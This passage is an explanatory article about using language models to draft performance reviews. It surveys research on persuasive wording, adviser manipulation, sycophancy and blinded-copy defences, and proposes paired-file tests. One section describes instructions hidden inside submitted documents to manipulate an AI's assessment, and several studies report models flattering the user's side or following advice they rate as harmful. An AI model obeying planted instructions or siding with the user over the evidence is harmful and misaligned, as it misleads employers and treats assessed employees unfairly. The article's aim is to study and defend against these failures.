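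Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, a gap that the paper reports as 25.6% of the lower score. On the models' scale, 3 meant "meets requirements," so hedging moved the average score from just above that level to below it. All seven models scored the confident answers higher. The gap was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 1.3 points. Telling the models to ignore hedging reduced the average gap by only about 11%.

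The two versions of each answer were supposed to have the same content, but some pairs did not. For example, when asked how they balance several projects, the hedged candidate says "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact," while the confident one also mentions task management tools. Part of the gap may therefore be fair credit for a more specific answer.

More recent evidence points the other way. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged whether each reply would change the poster's view. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply used more words expressing certainty, but such words had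 no significant effect on the models' judgments.

The two studies measured different things, because Chen and colleagues counted words such as "certainly," and a text can lack these words without hedging. A current model might ignore "certainly" but still mark a text down for saying "I think." An employer can check whether its model does this by having it assess the same self-evaluation with and without the hedges.

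A hedge should affect the assessment if it shows how well the author knows something, and the model should ignore one that only softens the tone. If P. writes "I think R. left the notes out," P. may not have looked, and a draft that drops "I think" makes P. sound more certain than P. was. In "I think one of my strengths is planning," the hedge is merely polite.

The Kharchenko study cites a count of hedges in job interviews, in which women used 22.1 per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. The difference is small, so penalizing hedges would probably mostly harm hesitant people of either sex.

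### Do models resist pleading?

The self-justifications backfired, which suggests that models resist open pleading but miss subtler influences, such as whose viewpoint a text takes and what it leaves out. Chen and colleagues' results offer some support for this. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals changed people's minds 41.7% of the time, but models on average predicted success for only 24.3%. There were only about 60 such replies, though. When replies combined emotion with arguments and appeals to credibility, the models found them persuasive more often than people did (65.9% against 57.1%).

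Appeals to credibility, such as claims of personal experience or expertise, generally influenced the models more than they influenced people. Wang and colleagues found that claims of expertise hardly matter, but their users stated only their level of expertise and their answer, whereas a reply like "I worked as a nurse for ten years, and this is what I saw" also gives reasons.

All eight models were also harder to persuade when they judged as outside observers than when they played the person who had posted the opinion. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's wrong predictions that a reply would succeed fell from 37.6% of its judgments as the poster to 8.6% as an observer. But its failures to recognize replies that had worked rose from 8.0% to 38.2%, so the change of role did not make it a better judge.

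Experiments that use models as graders fit less well with the idea that models resist pleading. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues added persuasive language to math solutions. All 14 models they tested were notably susceptible and often gave inflated scores to wrong solutions. Combining several persuasion techniques increased the effect.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Some answers came with a plain explanation and others with an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table gives averages for all 14 models.

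| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain explanations reduced the models' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, and deliberate persuasion reduced it by 12.5. Among the 41 techniques, the more rhetorical ones were no more or less effective than the others. Arguments that used threats misled the models about as much as arguments that gave a lot of information.

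The explanations made the models more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Without an explanation, the models accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.33. With a plain explanation, the ratio fell to 1.24. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so an employer that checked only accuracy could miss how many more wrong answers the model was accepting.

An explanation had to fit the question to have this effect. Generic text made the models slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much more likely to reject it. With a fitting explanation, the models accepted even 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

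Two fairly recent models did better, rejecting more wrong answers when these came with a plain explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. However, when Cai and colleagues tried another set of pictures, explanations led Luna to accept more wrong answers. GPT-5.4 is also fairly recent, but its rejection rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1%.

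Models don't reliably resist pleading, which backfires in some settings and works in others. Whether the text gives a plausible reason that fits the case seems to matter more. Likewise, in the workplace-chat experiment described earlier, an analyst's description of a plausible method moved the models' estimates far more than hints about the analyst's interests did. Grading pictures differs greatly from assessing people, but the result may still be relevant because a colleague's feedback often contains both a claim and an explanation for it.

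P. could therefore influence the draft without any emotional language. Suppose P. writes: "R. skips the handover notes because R. cares mainly about the resolution-time figures." The explanation is plausible, and the drop in resolution time in the ticket log seems to support it, but the log doesn't record why notes are missing. The model should check P.'s observation that notes are missing and leave out P.'s explanation unless there is evidence for it.

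### Spin and selective honesty

Medical researchers call writing *spin* when it makes a study's results look better than they are. An abstract might draw attention away from a result that was not statistically significant, overstate a treatment's benefits or play down its harms. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), a study of language models and spin, cites a finding that about 60% of abstracts contained spin in a sample of trials whose main result was not significant. It also cites an experiment on cancer trials in which spin made expert clinicians and researchers more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial.

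An author can also create spin by leaving out a total. P. could list four handovers that R. missed in March without saying how many R. was due to make. Missing four out of 40 is an occasional lapse, but missing four out of five is a serious problem. Checking for exaggerated language would not reveal the omission, so the model has to ask what the total was.

Models that review scientific papers can fail to detect missing content. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) reports that incomplete papers could receive higher ratings than complete ones. One model praised an empty paper as well written, with a novel methodology. A similar model might miss that R.'s self-evaluation never mentions customer satisfaction.

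Authors might also influence a model's review by choosing which weaknesses to disclose. *Are We There Yet?* compared the limitations disclosed in 500 papers with the criticisms in human and model reviews. It warns that authors could steer a model toward easily fixed weaknesses by disclosing them. The comparison doesn't prove that this works, since a model may repeat a disclosed limitation only because it is the paper's most important one. A direct test would add or remove the disclosure and leave the rest of the paper unchanged.

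A model may also judge authors more harshly for being honest about their faults. Howell and colleagues cite research that found models were biased against honest disclosure of limitations when reviewing papers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results are consistent with this, since narrators' self-critical sentences tended to increase blame. Some of this effect is reasonable, because an admission against one's own interest is usually good evidence. But it becomes unfair when the model compares people who were equally at fault and only one of them admitted it.

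Suppose R. admits in a self-evaluation that the team's backlog doubled in spring, while P., who leads another team with the same problem, doesn't mention it. A model that uses only the self-evaluations would list the backlog as R.'s weakness and not P.'s. If the support system records every team's backlog, the model should use those figures for both candidates. If it doesn't, the draft should at least attribute the information about R.'s backlog to R. The people filling the post can then see that R. volunteered it, and ask P. about the backlog on P.'s team.

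### Instructions to the AI inside a document

A submitted document may contain instructions aimed at the AI instead of the human reader. *Are We There Yet?* showed that authors could use such instructions to manipulate a model's review of their paper, and that human reviewers would have trouble noticing. An employee could try the same with a self-evaluation, or a colleague with peer feedback, and a manager who checks the documents by eye may miss the instructions.

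Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to obey such instructions, but a model may not follow that rule every time. An employer also can't detect the problem from the draft alone, since an unusually favorable assessment might be accurate.

A model that finds such an instruction should not follow it, and should tell the person who requested the draft which document contains it. The model shouldn't treat the instruction as proof that the person named on the document was dishonest, because they may have copied the text from a template or had someone else prepare the file. HR can ask how the instruction got there, while the model continues to assess the person's work on the remaining evidence.

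## Working methods that limit persuasion, and how to test them

The builder of a drafting tool can try to limit the effect of persuasive wording by giving the model an instruction, such as "ignore emotional language," or by splitting the work so that the model judges each claim in a run that excludes the text arguing for it. Splitting the work has worked better than such instructions in experiments, although none of them used performance reviews.

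### Following advice that the model rates as harmful

In the October 2026 version of *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave 24 tasks to six current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In four tasks the model had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses. In ten it had to pick the best of several listings for an item and avoid a scam. In the other ten it had to choose the only one of four code changes that fixed a security flaw.

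Another model, GPT-5, knew the right answer and sent advice. In some runs it was instructed to help the model, and in others to mislead it. When the item was a vintage car, the malicious adviser recommended a convertible at half the price of the others and urged the model to "bank the $40k+ savings." The helpful adviser warned that the same price was suspiciously low.

Bad advice cut the models' average success rate from 71.2% to 30.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero on the website tasks, but only from 70% to 60% on the code tasks. Models' success rates without advice were not significantly related to their success rates under bad advice.

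The models could mostly tell that the advice was bad. When the researchers asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), the malicious adviser's suggestions averaged −0.47 and the helpful adviser's +0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models failed because they trusted the adviser too readily, not because they couldn't evaluate the advice. This resembles the earlier finding that models can identify the more reliable of two sources without relying on it.

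### Rating the advice in a separate context

The remedy that Robinson and colleagues propose uses three runs of the model, each with its own context:

1. One run reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends.
2. Another run, which never sees the advice, rates that action from −1 to 1.
3. A third run, which sees neither the advice nor the rating, chooses its own action.

Ordinary code then updates a number between 0 and 1 that represents trust in the adviser. If *t* is the current trust and *v* is the rating, the calculation is

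*h* = (1 + *v*) ÷ 2

*b* = *h* × *t* ÷ (*h* × *t* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *t*))

new trust = *t* + step × |*v*| × (*b* − *t*)

The first line turns the rating into the likelihood that a helpful adviser would recommend this action. The second applies Bayes' rule. The third moves trust only part of the way to the result, and less far when the rating is close to zero (|*v*| is the rating's absolute value).

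Suppose trust starts at 0.5, the rating is −0.6 and the step is 0.5. Then *h* is 0.2, and *b* is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.41.

If the adviser and the model select different actions, the code compares this trust with the model's estimated success rate when working alone. A model with an estimated success rate of 70% would keep its own choice, because 0.7 is more than the trust value of 0.41.

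The researchers compared this method with warning the model in the prompt that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that it should follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct.

| Advice | No safeguard | Warning | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 30.6% | 48.7% | 66.9% |
| Good | 91.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

Separate contexts recovered 36.4 points of the loss from bad advice, and the warning recovered 18.1. But when the advice was good, separate contexts lowered success by 17.2 points and the warning lowered it by 15.6. *Under the Influence* describes separate contexts as largely keeping the benefits of good advice, but its own figures don't support this. With separate contexts and good advice, the models succeeded only 2.7 points more often than with no advice.

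The formula helps explain why. A single rating of 0.54 raises trust from its starting value of 0.5 to only 0.57, so a model with a 70% success rate would still ignore the adviser. The rating would have to exceed about 0.89 to change the model's choice. In the shopping and coding tasks, where the model made just one decision, the method therefore protected models largely by making them disregard advice.

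A builder can lower the threshold for accepting advice. When the researchers set it at 0.5 instead of the model's own success rate, success with good advice rose from 72% to 93% in shopping and from 83% to 100% in coding. Success with bad advice fell from 67% to 58% in shopping and from 63% to 55% in coding. The better setting depends on how often advice is bad. Most colleagues are not trying to sabotage an assessment, so a drafting tool that discarded nearly everything they wrote would be safe from manipulation but not very useful.

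The method also needs accurate ratings. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the models were worse at recognizing bad moves, and the simple warning protected them better than separate contexts did.

### Asking a model to ignore what it knows

Removing information works differently from telling a model to disregard it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, January 2026) compared the two using 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. The paper varied the person's race and gender, and included a version of each decision that mentioned neither. A model that ignored race and gender would give the same answer to every version of a decision.

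The table shows how much two models' answers differed from those they gave to the version without race and gender. Differences are in the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes," so each point multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

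All three instructions moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information. They partly reduced the average advantage of some groups, but they also changed the models' answers in other ways, such as making Qwen more likely to say "yes." Putting a cleaned-up version in the same conversation and telling the model to consider only that text didn't solve the problem either, with distances of 3.81 and 7.25.

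Christian and Mazor then let the models consult a *blinded copy*, a fresh run of the same model that receives the material with chosen information removed. The models mostly accepted the copy's answer. Their decisions came closer to the blind ones than they had under any instruction, and no longer significantly favored any group.

The models were worse at preparing material for the copy. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never mentioned either outright, but it left in a gendered pronoun 33% of the time, and Qwen did so 78% of the time. The researchers therefore did the redacting themselves when they tested whether models accept a copy's answer. For the same reason, a builder should have software do the redacting wherever possible.

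### Sixty disputes

Christian and Mazor's other experiment is closer to drafting a personnel file. They wrote 60 disputes between two people over matters such as shared property, work and inheritance, and gave the models both people's accounts in full. Only the labels and the order changed between versions. In one dispute, for example, the user was either the roommate who washes up immediately or the one who leaves the dishes to soak. The models had to say whether they sided with "You" or "Them."

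Being the user shifted GPT-4.1's log odds in that person's favor by 9.34 on average, enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against someone into 100 to 1 in their favor. For Qwen the shift was 16.10, and it favored the user in all 60 disputes. The model always had both accounts, so one-sided information can't explain these results, though it could explain some of the viewpoint results in the previous section.

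Instructions again failed to correct the shift. Qwen's stayed above 11 whatever the researchers told it. GPT-4.1's shrank to between 2.5 and 6.6 when they told it to ignore who the user was or to answer as if it didn't know. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favored the other person by 5.94.

For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q." GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, which left much less bias than any instruction did. Some bias remained, partly because GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict more often when it favored the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%).

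Christian and Mazor call this "knowingly" sycophantic, since the model had access to an unbiased answer and gave a different one. That may overinterpret the result, because the label could have influenced the final answer in the same way as before. Either way, the builder should save the blind verdict so that a person can see when the final one differs.

Both models are old, and Qwen2.5-7B is small. Newer models may be less biased toward the user, but they still have trouble keeping information out of their writing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while knowing a secret word they were not to reveal. A guesser choosing between two options was right 78.1% of the time for stories by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% by chance. When the model had instructions to avoid anything associated with the word, the guesser was right only 25% of the time. Those stories still gave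 away information about the word, because anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse each guess and be right 75% of the time.

The result supports keeping S.'s complaint out of the context in which a model drafts R.'s assessment. A model that has read the complaint might hint at it in a remark about R.'s manner, or avoid mentioning R.'s temper so carefully that readers notice the omission.

### Questions and opposite assumptions

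Some changes to the prompt do help, even when the model keeps all its information. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 questions without clear answers and reworded each as statements and expressions of belief. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when replying to the questions, but much more when replying to the same ideas as statements. Sycophancy also rose with the user's certainty.

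Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Sycophancy fell further when a separate run rewrote the statement and passed on only the question. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, and less than the instruction did. Two of the tested models also graded the replies, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

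Before checking any records, a drafting tool could turn the claim "R. is careless about handovers" into a question that doesn't suggest an answer, such as "How complete are R.'s handovers?"

A model can also consider the opposite of what the user suggests. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added opposing nudges, such as "I'm certain" that someone was or wasn't at fault, with no new facts. On conflicts from the same Reddit forum as in the previous section, Mistral Large 3 was about 3.3 times as likely to blame the narrator when the user leaned toward blame as when the user leaned against it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio was about 1.3.

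They then gave models ten worked examples of a short routine. The model notes what the user is suggesting, works out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, answers from general knowledge, and then settles on a final answer. On debate questions, this reduced the effect of the nudges to near zero for most models, while simply telling them not to be sycophantic sometimes increased it. With the routine, Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence, but Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with users more than it should have.

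These experiments suggest that telling a model to do something works better than telling it to forget something. The warning in *Under the Influence* reversed nearly half of the loss caused by bad advice, and Wu and colleagues' sentence about intentions and incentives also helped somewhat. The studies used different models and tasks, so this rule is tentative.

### A procedure for R.'s file

The procedure below uses separate contexts and blinded copies for the invented file. It is inferred from experiments on shopping, coding, loans and quarrels, and nobody seems to have tested it on personnel files.

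1. **Extract the claims.** A separate run reads each document and lists its factual claims in plain language. It leaves out the author's name and any rhetoric, but notes whether the author reports having seen the event and how sure they are. Software stores the original passage and the author's name under a number.
2. **Check the records.** A blinded copy receives the numbered claims as questions, along with the records. It marks each claim as supported, contradicted or open, and notes how much it would matter to the senior post if true.
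3. **Bring back the stakes.** Software adds each author's entry from the table of stakes and shows which claims come from the same person.
4. **Weigh the claims.** A final run decides how far to rely on each claim, then writes the draft. Whenever it departs from the blinded copy's judgment, it gives a reason.

Here is how three claims might go through it:

| Original claim | Extracted claim | Result of the check | After the stakes return |
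|---|---|---|---|
| R.: "I cut resolution time by 30%" | Resolution time fell by 30% | Contradicted: the log shows 18% | Use 18%, whoever made the claim |
| P.: "R. skips the handover notes because R. cares mainly about the resolution-time figures" | Some handovers lacked notes | Open until someone looks at the tickets | P. is a rival, so look for another witness if the tickets don't settle it |
| Q.: R. was wonderful with a new colleague | R. helped a new colleague | Open | Q. is a friend who needs a reference, so ask the new colleague |

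P.'s guess about R.'s motives drops out in the first step.

M.'s opinions should go through the procedure too. If M. writes "I've always found R. a bit abrasive" in the request for a draft, the software should move the remark into the file as a claim by M. and leave only the instructions in the request. The 60 disputes suggest that a model may otherwise favor M.'s view just because M. is the user.

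The run that extracts the claims still has to read the persuasive text, so it could soften a criticism or miss an awkward fact. Someone can check for these errors by comparing its list with the stored passages. Redaction will also be imperfect. A sentence such as "my team closed more tickets than ever" identifies R. without a name, and removing every such clue could remove the claim too.

A larger problem is that personnel files contain many claims that nobody can judge by reasoning alone. In *Under the Influence*, the model could see the listing or the code and could often work out whether the advice was bad. P.'s sentence, by contrast, doesn't show whether R. really left out the notes. The blinded copy's answer can only be as reliable as the records it receives, and if there are none, it should answer "open" rather than guess.

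*Under the Influence* also reports that separate contexts consistently used more output tokens than the warning. An annual review that affects someone's pay probably justifies a few more runs, but a quick summary of comments before a weekly meeting may not.

### Why the stakes have to come back

Blinding works well, but authors' stakes should not be hidden from the model permanently, because an author's stake is evidence about whether a statement is true. Race and gender, by contrast, should have no effect on whether someone gets a loan, so a lending model loses nothing by never receiving them.

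A model not given the author of each claim would have to treat a rival's criticism like a neutral colleague's. It would also give too little weight to a rival's praise, and might count two criticisms by P. as agreement between two colleagues. Christian and Mazor likewise note that knowing certain facts can make a decision fairer.

Adding the stakes back later shows their effect. Suppose the blinded copy rates P.'s claim as very important for the post, but the final run leaves it out, giving the reason "P. is a rival." A manager can see that this goes too far, since rivalry is a reason to check the claim, not drop it. If the model had been told about the rivalry from the start, the draft might have omitted the claim without explanation.

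### Testing a tool with paired files

An employer can test a drafting tool by giving it two versions of a file that differ in one respect. The draft should change if only an author's stake differs, at least when the author's word is the only evidence, but it should stay the same if only the style differs. The test applies whether the tool uses the procedure above or gives a model the whole file at once.

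| What changes | What the file contains | What the draft should do |
|---|---|---|
| P. is a rival or has no stake | P.'s unconfirmed criticism of R. | Rely on it less if P. is a rival |
| P. is a rival or has no stake | P.'s specific praise of R. | Rely on it more if P. is a rival |
| P. is a rival or has no stake | A claim by P. that the ticket log confirms | Stay the same |
| P. writes plainly or persuasively | The same facts from P. | Stay the same |
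| P.'s feedback comes before or after Q.'s | The same documents | Stay the same |

The pairs with praise and with the ticket log are included to catch a tool that trusts rivals less regardless of what they write. Such a tool would pass with the criticism but fail with these pairs.

Each draft then needs a score. For example, two people who don't know which version they are reading could rate from 1 to 5 how firmly it presents R. as neglecting handovers. A model could do the rating more cheaply, but its ratings need checking against people's. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that models scoring essays gave precise but inaccurate scores, with each model erring in its own direction. If a model is always half a point too harsh, the error does little damage here because it cancels when the employer subtracts one draft's score from the other's, but the test would be invalid if the model were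 harsher on some styles than others.

The two versions must differ in only one respect. Christian and Mazor started with an existing set of 70 decisions, for which a model had written 9,450 versions covering different races, genders and ages. After removing the words for race, they compared groups of versions that should have been identical, and 91% of the groups still contained differences. In one scenario, the model described 30-year-old military applicants as "young" or "not young" depending on their race and gender. The researchers replaced these texts with templates in which only the chosen words change.

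A template works well for testing stakes, since only one line of the file has to change: "P. has applied for the same post" or "P. has not applied for the post." Style is harder to test because the whole text changes. Two people should list the facts in both versions and compare the lists, because the persuasive version may contain an extra example.

### Measuring run-to-run variation first

Models often write different drafts from the same file, so the employer should first run the tool several times on one file and score the results. If the scores typically differ by half a point, a half-point gap between two versions of the file means little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, in which the true difference is known to be zero. The earlier method it adapts also included changes known to have an effect. For R.'s file,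 the employer could replace the ticket log with one in which resolution time rose. If the test can't detect the effect of that change on the draft, it isn't sensitive enough to detect subtler effects.

Variation depends heavily on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well models agreed with themselves over three runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested other models on the same benchmark and found scores of 0.917 to 0.992. An employer can't rely on either paper's figures and has to measure its own tool.

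Consistent drafts can still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B's verdicts matched its own majority verdict 98.7% of the time on a set of difficult comparisons, but its verdict changed in 36.7% of them when the two answers swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdict changed in only 2.0%. The test should therefore include a pair that differs only in the order of the documents.

The employer should test the tool at the *temperature* its managers will use. This setting controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get rid of variation between drafts, unless the aim is to study the model at that lower temperature. Suppose a tool includes P.'s criticism in 60% of its drafts when P. is a rival and in 90% when P. has no stake. At a temperature of zero it might include the criticism every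 time in both cases, and the test would miss the difference.

Results from one model also don't carry over to another. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models judging answers agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, but with one another only 76% of the time.

### How many pairs the test needs

The employer calculates the difference between the two scores in each pair, then averages the differences. If the average difference to be detected is *d* and the differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the number of pairs needed is about

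(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size *d*. To detect a shift of 0.2 points when the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, the employer needs 7.84 × 16, or about 126 pairs. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take four times as many, about 500.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of files needed, because a file that produces a harsh draft in one version will usually produce one in the other. Suppose the scores for each version have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the two versions correlate at 0.5. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 0.8, and 126 files are enough. If the employer used different files for the two versions, it would need about 250 for each.

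Drafting from each version several times further reduces the number of files needed. If repeated drafts from the same file have a standard deviation of 0.5, chance accounts for 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 of the total variance of the differences, which is 0.8² = 0.64. Averaging four drafts per version cuts that 0.5 to 0.125 and the total to 0.265, so about 52 pairs are enough. The tool has to write 416 drafts instead of 252, but people write and check far fewer files.

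The employer must not count those repeated drafts as extra pairs, or treat several pairs made from one basic file, such as ten versions of R.'s, as independent. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping in a reading test made the results look about three times as precise as they were.

### Reading the results

A small test can miss a real effect of style, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that style has no effect. The employer should decide before the test how large an effect it would tolerate, for example 0.2 points in either direction, and pass the tool only if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies within that limit.

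With 126 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval extends about 0.14 on each side of the average. If persuasive wording shifts the score by 0.05 on average, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.19 and the tool passes. If the average shift is 0.10, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.24. The true effect could then be larger than the employer is willing to accept, so the tool needs more testing even though the shift isn't statistically significant.

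An average near zero can also hide large effects on individuals. If persuasive wording makes half the drafts a point harsher and the other half a point kinder, the average shift is zero but every assessment is off by a point. Christian and Mazor make the same point about GPT-4.1, which favored the user in most disputes and the other person in some. The employer should also compare the average size of the score changes, ignoring direction, with the average change between two runs on an identical file. If persuasive wording typically changes the score by 0.9 and an ordinary rerun changes it by 0.5, the wording is affecting the scores.

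A larger shift in response to a witness's stake isn't always better. If the draft mentions P.'s criticism when P. has no stake but omits it when P. is a rival, the tool discounts interested testimony too much. People should read some of the pairs with the largest differences, because a score can't show whether the tool asked for another witness or just dropped the claim.

The employer should repeat the test whenever the tool's builder changes the model or the prompt, using some pairs that the builder has never seen. Otherwise the builder could adjust the prompt until the tool passes on R. and P. without improving how it handles other people's files.

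## Writing the draft and letting the person assessed answer it

Once the model has checked the claims and weighed the sources' stakes, its wording should show how credible each claim is, since the draft won't contain probabilities. For any claim that matters, the reader needs to know who made it, what that person could have seen, what the records show, who disputes it and what is missing.

The choice of verb can suggest whether a claim is true. "P. points out that R. left notes out" accepts the claim, while "P. alleges" casts doubt on it. "P. reports" does neither, so the model should use it for everyone. A hedge should also give its reason. If the draft says "R. may have left notes out, but nobody has checked the tickets," the manager knows what to check.

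### Rewriting a paragraph about R.

Suppose P. took over some of R.'s tickets in March and lists four that lacked notes, Q. watched R. train a new colleague, and M. thinks R. is ready for the senior post. A model might write:

> R. is a results-driven leader who cut resolution time by 30%. Colleagues enjoy working with R., but concerns have been raised about R.'s temper and careless handovers. R. tends to put metrics ahead of teamwork and may not yet be ready for a senior role.

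A better version would be:

> R. reports a 30% cut in resolution time; the ticket log shows 18%, from 10.0 to 8.2 hours. R. credits a new ticket-sorting system, but the file contains no other evidence about the cause. A colleague who took over tickets from R. in March reports that four lacked notes. Nobody has checked those tickets yet, and the file does not show how many R. handed over. Another colleague saw R. train a new team member. M. considers R. ready for the senior post. The file contains no customer-satisfaction scores or team feedback on R.'s leadership.

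| First version | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "cut resolution time by 30%" | Gives both figures and their sources | The log contradicts R.'s figure and doesn't show who caused the fall |
| "Colleagues enjoy working with R." | Describes what one colleague saw | Only Q. praised R., and others can check an event |
| "concerns have been raised about R.'s temper" | Leaves it out | It comes from S.'s complaint, which belongs with HR |
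| "careless handovers" | Gives the number, the month and what is unknown | Four tickets don't establish a habit, and R. can answer a specific claim |
| "put metrics ahead of teamwork" | Leaves it out | It is P.'s guess about R.'s motives |
| "may not yet be ready" | Gives M.'s opinion under M.'s name | Nobody in the file wrote this, and M. thinks the opposite |
| No mention of gaps | Lists two | The reader might otherwise take silence for good news |

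The second version is about twice as long, which is a burden for a manager with a dozen reviews to read. It can get shorter as people answer the open questions. If R. explains that 30% was the figure for December alone, the draft can drop that number and keep the 18%. If someone opens the four tickets and finds the notes, the point about handovers can be cut.

### What models do to hedges and attributions

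Models often lose this kind of detail when they reword a text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. The researchers used another model, whose judgments they had compared with those of 129 people, to classify whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrased scientific sentences differed in certainty. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The 129 people agreed only weakly with one another, so many readers wouldn't notice some of these changes.

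The problem was smaller in whole documents, which are closer to a personnel file. When models summarized academic abstracts, the certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases outnumbered decreases by at least three to one. In full radiology reports, it changed in only 2% to 5% of statements. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they had not checked the whole-document method against human judgment.

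Larger models also changed the certainty of scientific findings when they rewrote them as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 56% of the sentences and GPT-5.4 in 46%, but about two thirds of GPT-5.4's changes made the sentence less certain. An employer should therefore check its tool for drafts that understate certainty as well as ones that overstate it.

Repeated rewriting can make statements sound more certain than the originals. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A comment by P. might be rewritten for a summary of peer feedback, again for a first draft, and again when a manager asks for it to read better, so each rewrite should start from the stored original passages, not from the previous version.

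Models can turn hedged claims into definite ones when they reword medical documents. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three models 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia" to summarize for other clinicians or rewrite for patients. When the new text still mentioned a condition, the models kept its original level of certainty less than half the time, and they turned roughly two in five into definite statements. These figures are rough because software picked out the phrases by fixed rules, and two reviewers found only 82% of a sample correct.

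Attributions can disappear in the same way. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about 300 documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they stated someone's opinion as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. Some answers used phrases like "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way, which is the same fault as "concerns have been raised." The sample is small and one person coded it, so the study is better evidence that this type of error occurs than of how common it is.

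A summary can also make a dispute look settled by leaving out one side. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives one example, about a drug recall. The company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, while investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration traced it to the company's own plant. A model's summary included the claim about the supplier, which came from the party with the most to lose, and left out the investigators' finding.

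Finally, models often generalize beyond their sources. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the source in 26% to 73% of cases, and most models did so even when told to be accurate. A model drafting an assessment could similarly turn "four tickets in March" into "R. neglects handovers."

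Instructions reduce these errors but don't remove them. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported, the share of altered news sentences fell from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty no longer outnumbered decreases. When Du and colleagues used a similar instruction, their best result preserved 63% of certainty levels.

A builder might do more by having a separate run of the model compare each sentence of the draft with the stored passage and flag any that states the claim more firmly or broadly, or omits who made it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in Du and colleagues' study, classified the certainty of a phrase correctly 78% of the time when asked directly, although it often failed to preserve that certainty in its own summaries. Nobody seems to have tested such a check on personnel files.

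### How far people correct AI drafts

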